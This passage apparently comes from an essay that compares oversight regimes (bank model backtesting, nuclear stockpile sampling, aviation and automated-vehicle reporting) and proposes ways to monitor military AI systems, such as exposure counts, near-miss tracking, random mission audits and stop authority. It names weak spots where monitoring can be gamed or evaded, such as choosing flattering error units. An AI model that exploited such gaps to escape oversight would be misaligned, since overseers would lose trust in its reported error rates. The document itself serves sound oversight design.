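| 5–9 | The bank usually has to hold more capital |
| 10 or more | The supervisor presumes that the model is faulty and imposes the largest increase |

With a correct model, losses should exceed the forecast on 2.5 days on average, and there is an 11 per cent chance that they will do so on five or more. If the true rate is three days in 100, there is still a 13 per cent chance that no consequence follows. Neither error rate is trivial, but everyone knows the limits in advance, so a manager who likes the model cannot dismiss them afterwards.

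This check works because a bank learns its trading loss by the evening. It is much harder to check a model that predicts whether somebody will repay a ten-year loan, because the outcome can take years to learn. It is harder still to check a detector when nobody visits the targets to see whether it identified them correctly.

### Stored nuclear weapons

The United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992, so it has to assess its ageing stockpile by other means. Each year, staff take a sample of weapons out of service, dismantle them and test the components in laboratories. They refit some with instruments in place of nuclear material and drop them from aircraft or launch them on missiles.

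For many years the Department of Energy took 11 weapons of each type annually. If a defect affects a share *p* of the weapons, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one defective weapon is about

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a defect affects 10 per cent of weapons, testing a year's 11 samples gives a 69 per cent chance of finding it, and testing two years' samples gives a 90 per cent chance. If the defect affects only 1 per cent, the chance over two years is 20 per cent, and reaching 90 per cent would require testing 230 weapons. The programme was designed to find common defects, and it has found some. In the 1970s, surveillance showed that the explosive in the W68 missile warhead was deteriorating, and the government rebuilt more than 3,000 of the warheads.

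The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command each write an annual assessment of the results under their own names. The secretaries of energy and defence pass these assessments to the president, who sends them to Congress. By law, the laboratories must also use red teams to challenge the assessments. Officials can withdraw a weapon before its fault is fixed. In 1990, for example, Defence Secretary Dick Cheney removed a type of nuclear missile from bombers on alert because of concern about what would happen in a fire.

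Secrecy about nuclear weapons has not prevented outside checks. In 2001 and 2006 the US energy department's inspector general publicly reported backlogs of overdue tests without revealing how any weapon worked. The public knows much less about how fielded military AI is monitored.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who reports to whom | How fast | Exposure figure | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
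| US civil aviation | Airlines to the NTSB, manufacturers to the FAA | Immediately for accidents, 24 hours for certain defects | Flights and flight hours | The FAA |
| US military aviation | Units to their service's safety office | Promptly after a serious accident | Flight hours | Commanders and the services |
| US automated vehicles | Named companies to NHTSA | 5 days or monthly | None required by NHTSA's order | NHTSA, some state regulators |
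| US banking | Model users to the bank's managers, whom regulators inspect | Mostly on the bank's own schedule | Loans, forecasts or trading days | The bank, or regulators using general powers |
| US nuclear stockpile | Laboratories to the government and Congress | Yearly, with separate inquiries into defects | Weapons sampled | Senior officials and the president |

### What could carry over to military AI

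Exposure, meaning how much a system is used, is the easiest feature to copy. NHTSA's crash data lack mileage because its order does not require companies to report it. An army owns its drones, so it can have each one record hours flown, images searched and boxes drawn around detected objects, by software version. For a decision-support system, it would have to choose a unit, such as recommendations shown to an operator. If two tools make the same number of errors per strike, one that makes ten recommendations for each strike will look safer per recommendation than one that makes two. Publishing or sharing the error rate for more than one unit would make this harder to exploit.

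Another practice is to count near misses, where a second source corrects a wrong "military" label after somebody has proposed a strike. These should be more common than wrongful strikes, which are rare. Suppose such corrections follow 1 in 100 proposals and wrongful strikes follow 1 in 10,000. With a 5 per cent false alarm rate and 80 per cent power, it would take about 800 proposals to detect a doubling of the correction rate and about 80,000 to detect a doubling of the wrongful strike rate. A rise in corrections could mean either that more labels are wrong or that analysts are checking more carefully, so the army should plant known errors to see whether analysts are catching a larger share.

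Separate investigations of safety and responsibility would also help. An analyst who approved a wrong target may be the only person who knows that he had stopped looking at the images because he had six minutes for each. He is unlikely to tell an officer who can punish him. A safety board that promised him confidentiality could learn this and change the workload, while a second board gathered its own evidence on responsibility. The second board is essential because the promise of confidentiality must not protect a war crime from investigation. It should also publish its findings so that the families of the dead can learn what happened.

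Nuclear sampling needs adapting. Every copy of a detector may run identical software, so taking 22 drones out of service would mostly test their cameras. The army should instead sample what the detector does, for example by checking 22 randomly chosen missions against better evidence. If a fault affects a tenth of missions and the evidence always reveals it, this check would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one instance. If a named official also had to sign an annual letter, that person would have to ask for the results.

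An army could adopt aviation's practice of sending a directive to every user of a type of system at once, and banking's practice of setting limits with consequences that nobody can renegotiate after a bad result. The Boeing and Waymo cases are both warnings about who has the power to stop a system. Boeing's regulator had that power and an estimate of the risk, but waited. In the Waymo case, the people best placed to see the danger to children around school buses could only write letters. A military unit or outside investigator with strong evidence should be able to force a quick decision from an official who did not buy the system, even if the decision is to keep it running.

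### The objection from war

Sceptics can point out that these regimes deal mostly with wear, mistakes and bad luck, whereas a military system faces an opponent who can learn from its failures. Catastrophic errors may also be too rare to give a useful count, and the army may not know how many chances for error there were. If so, an aviation-style error rate would have little meaning, however precise it looked.

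Military aircraft carry weapons, fly secret missions and operate under pressure, yet the services still count flight hours and investigate accidents. Missing data on how much a system is used is therefore largely a matter of choice. Serious accidents can be too rare for yearly counts to show whether risk has changed. If an aircraft type flies 50,000 hours a year at a rate of 2 serious accidents per 100,000 hours, one accident is expected each year, but there is a 26 per cent chance of two or more even if the underlying risk has not changed. Near misses are therefore worth monitoring as well, and the Air Force also analyses recorder data from ordinary flights.

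Aviation is weakest as a model for handling failures that an opponent causes. US accident statistics leave out aircraft that enemy action damages or destroys, so the success of military aviation safety comes from the part of its work most like civilian flying. Specialists from the Pentagon's Joint Combat Assessment Team examine battle damage, identify the weapon that caused it, and advise crews and designers. An army could similarly keep one record of AI failures caused by snow, cameras and updates, and another of suspected deception, which intelligence staff would investigate. Staff would sometimes have to guess which record a failure belongs in, because a misclassified truck full of ammunition looks like an ordinary error until someone learns who loaded it.

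Mistakes by a military AI system can also be harder to discover than military aircraft crashes. When an aircraft crashes, its owner knows it is missing and there is a wreck to examine, but when a detector overlooks a tank, there may be nothing to investigate. An army that records every use of the detector can still calculate a misleadingly low failure rate if it finds few of the mistakes, so it needs random checks as well as counts of use.

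Aircraft also change slowly. A fleet can fly for decades with much the same design, so each year's flying hours add to what the service knows about it. If a supplier replaces a language model every month, most of the recorded use will be of versions no longer in service. The army can pool results across versions only if it has tested that they fail in similar ways, and the experiments on successive OpenAI models give little reason to assume they do. Aviation's methods fit fairly well for a detector whose software changes twice a year, but with a constantly updated planning agent the army would have to slow the replacements or accept that it will never have a long safety record for the version in use.
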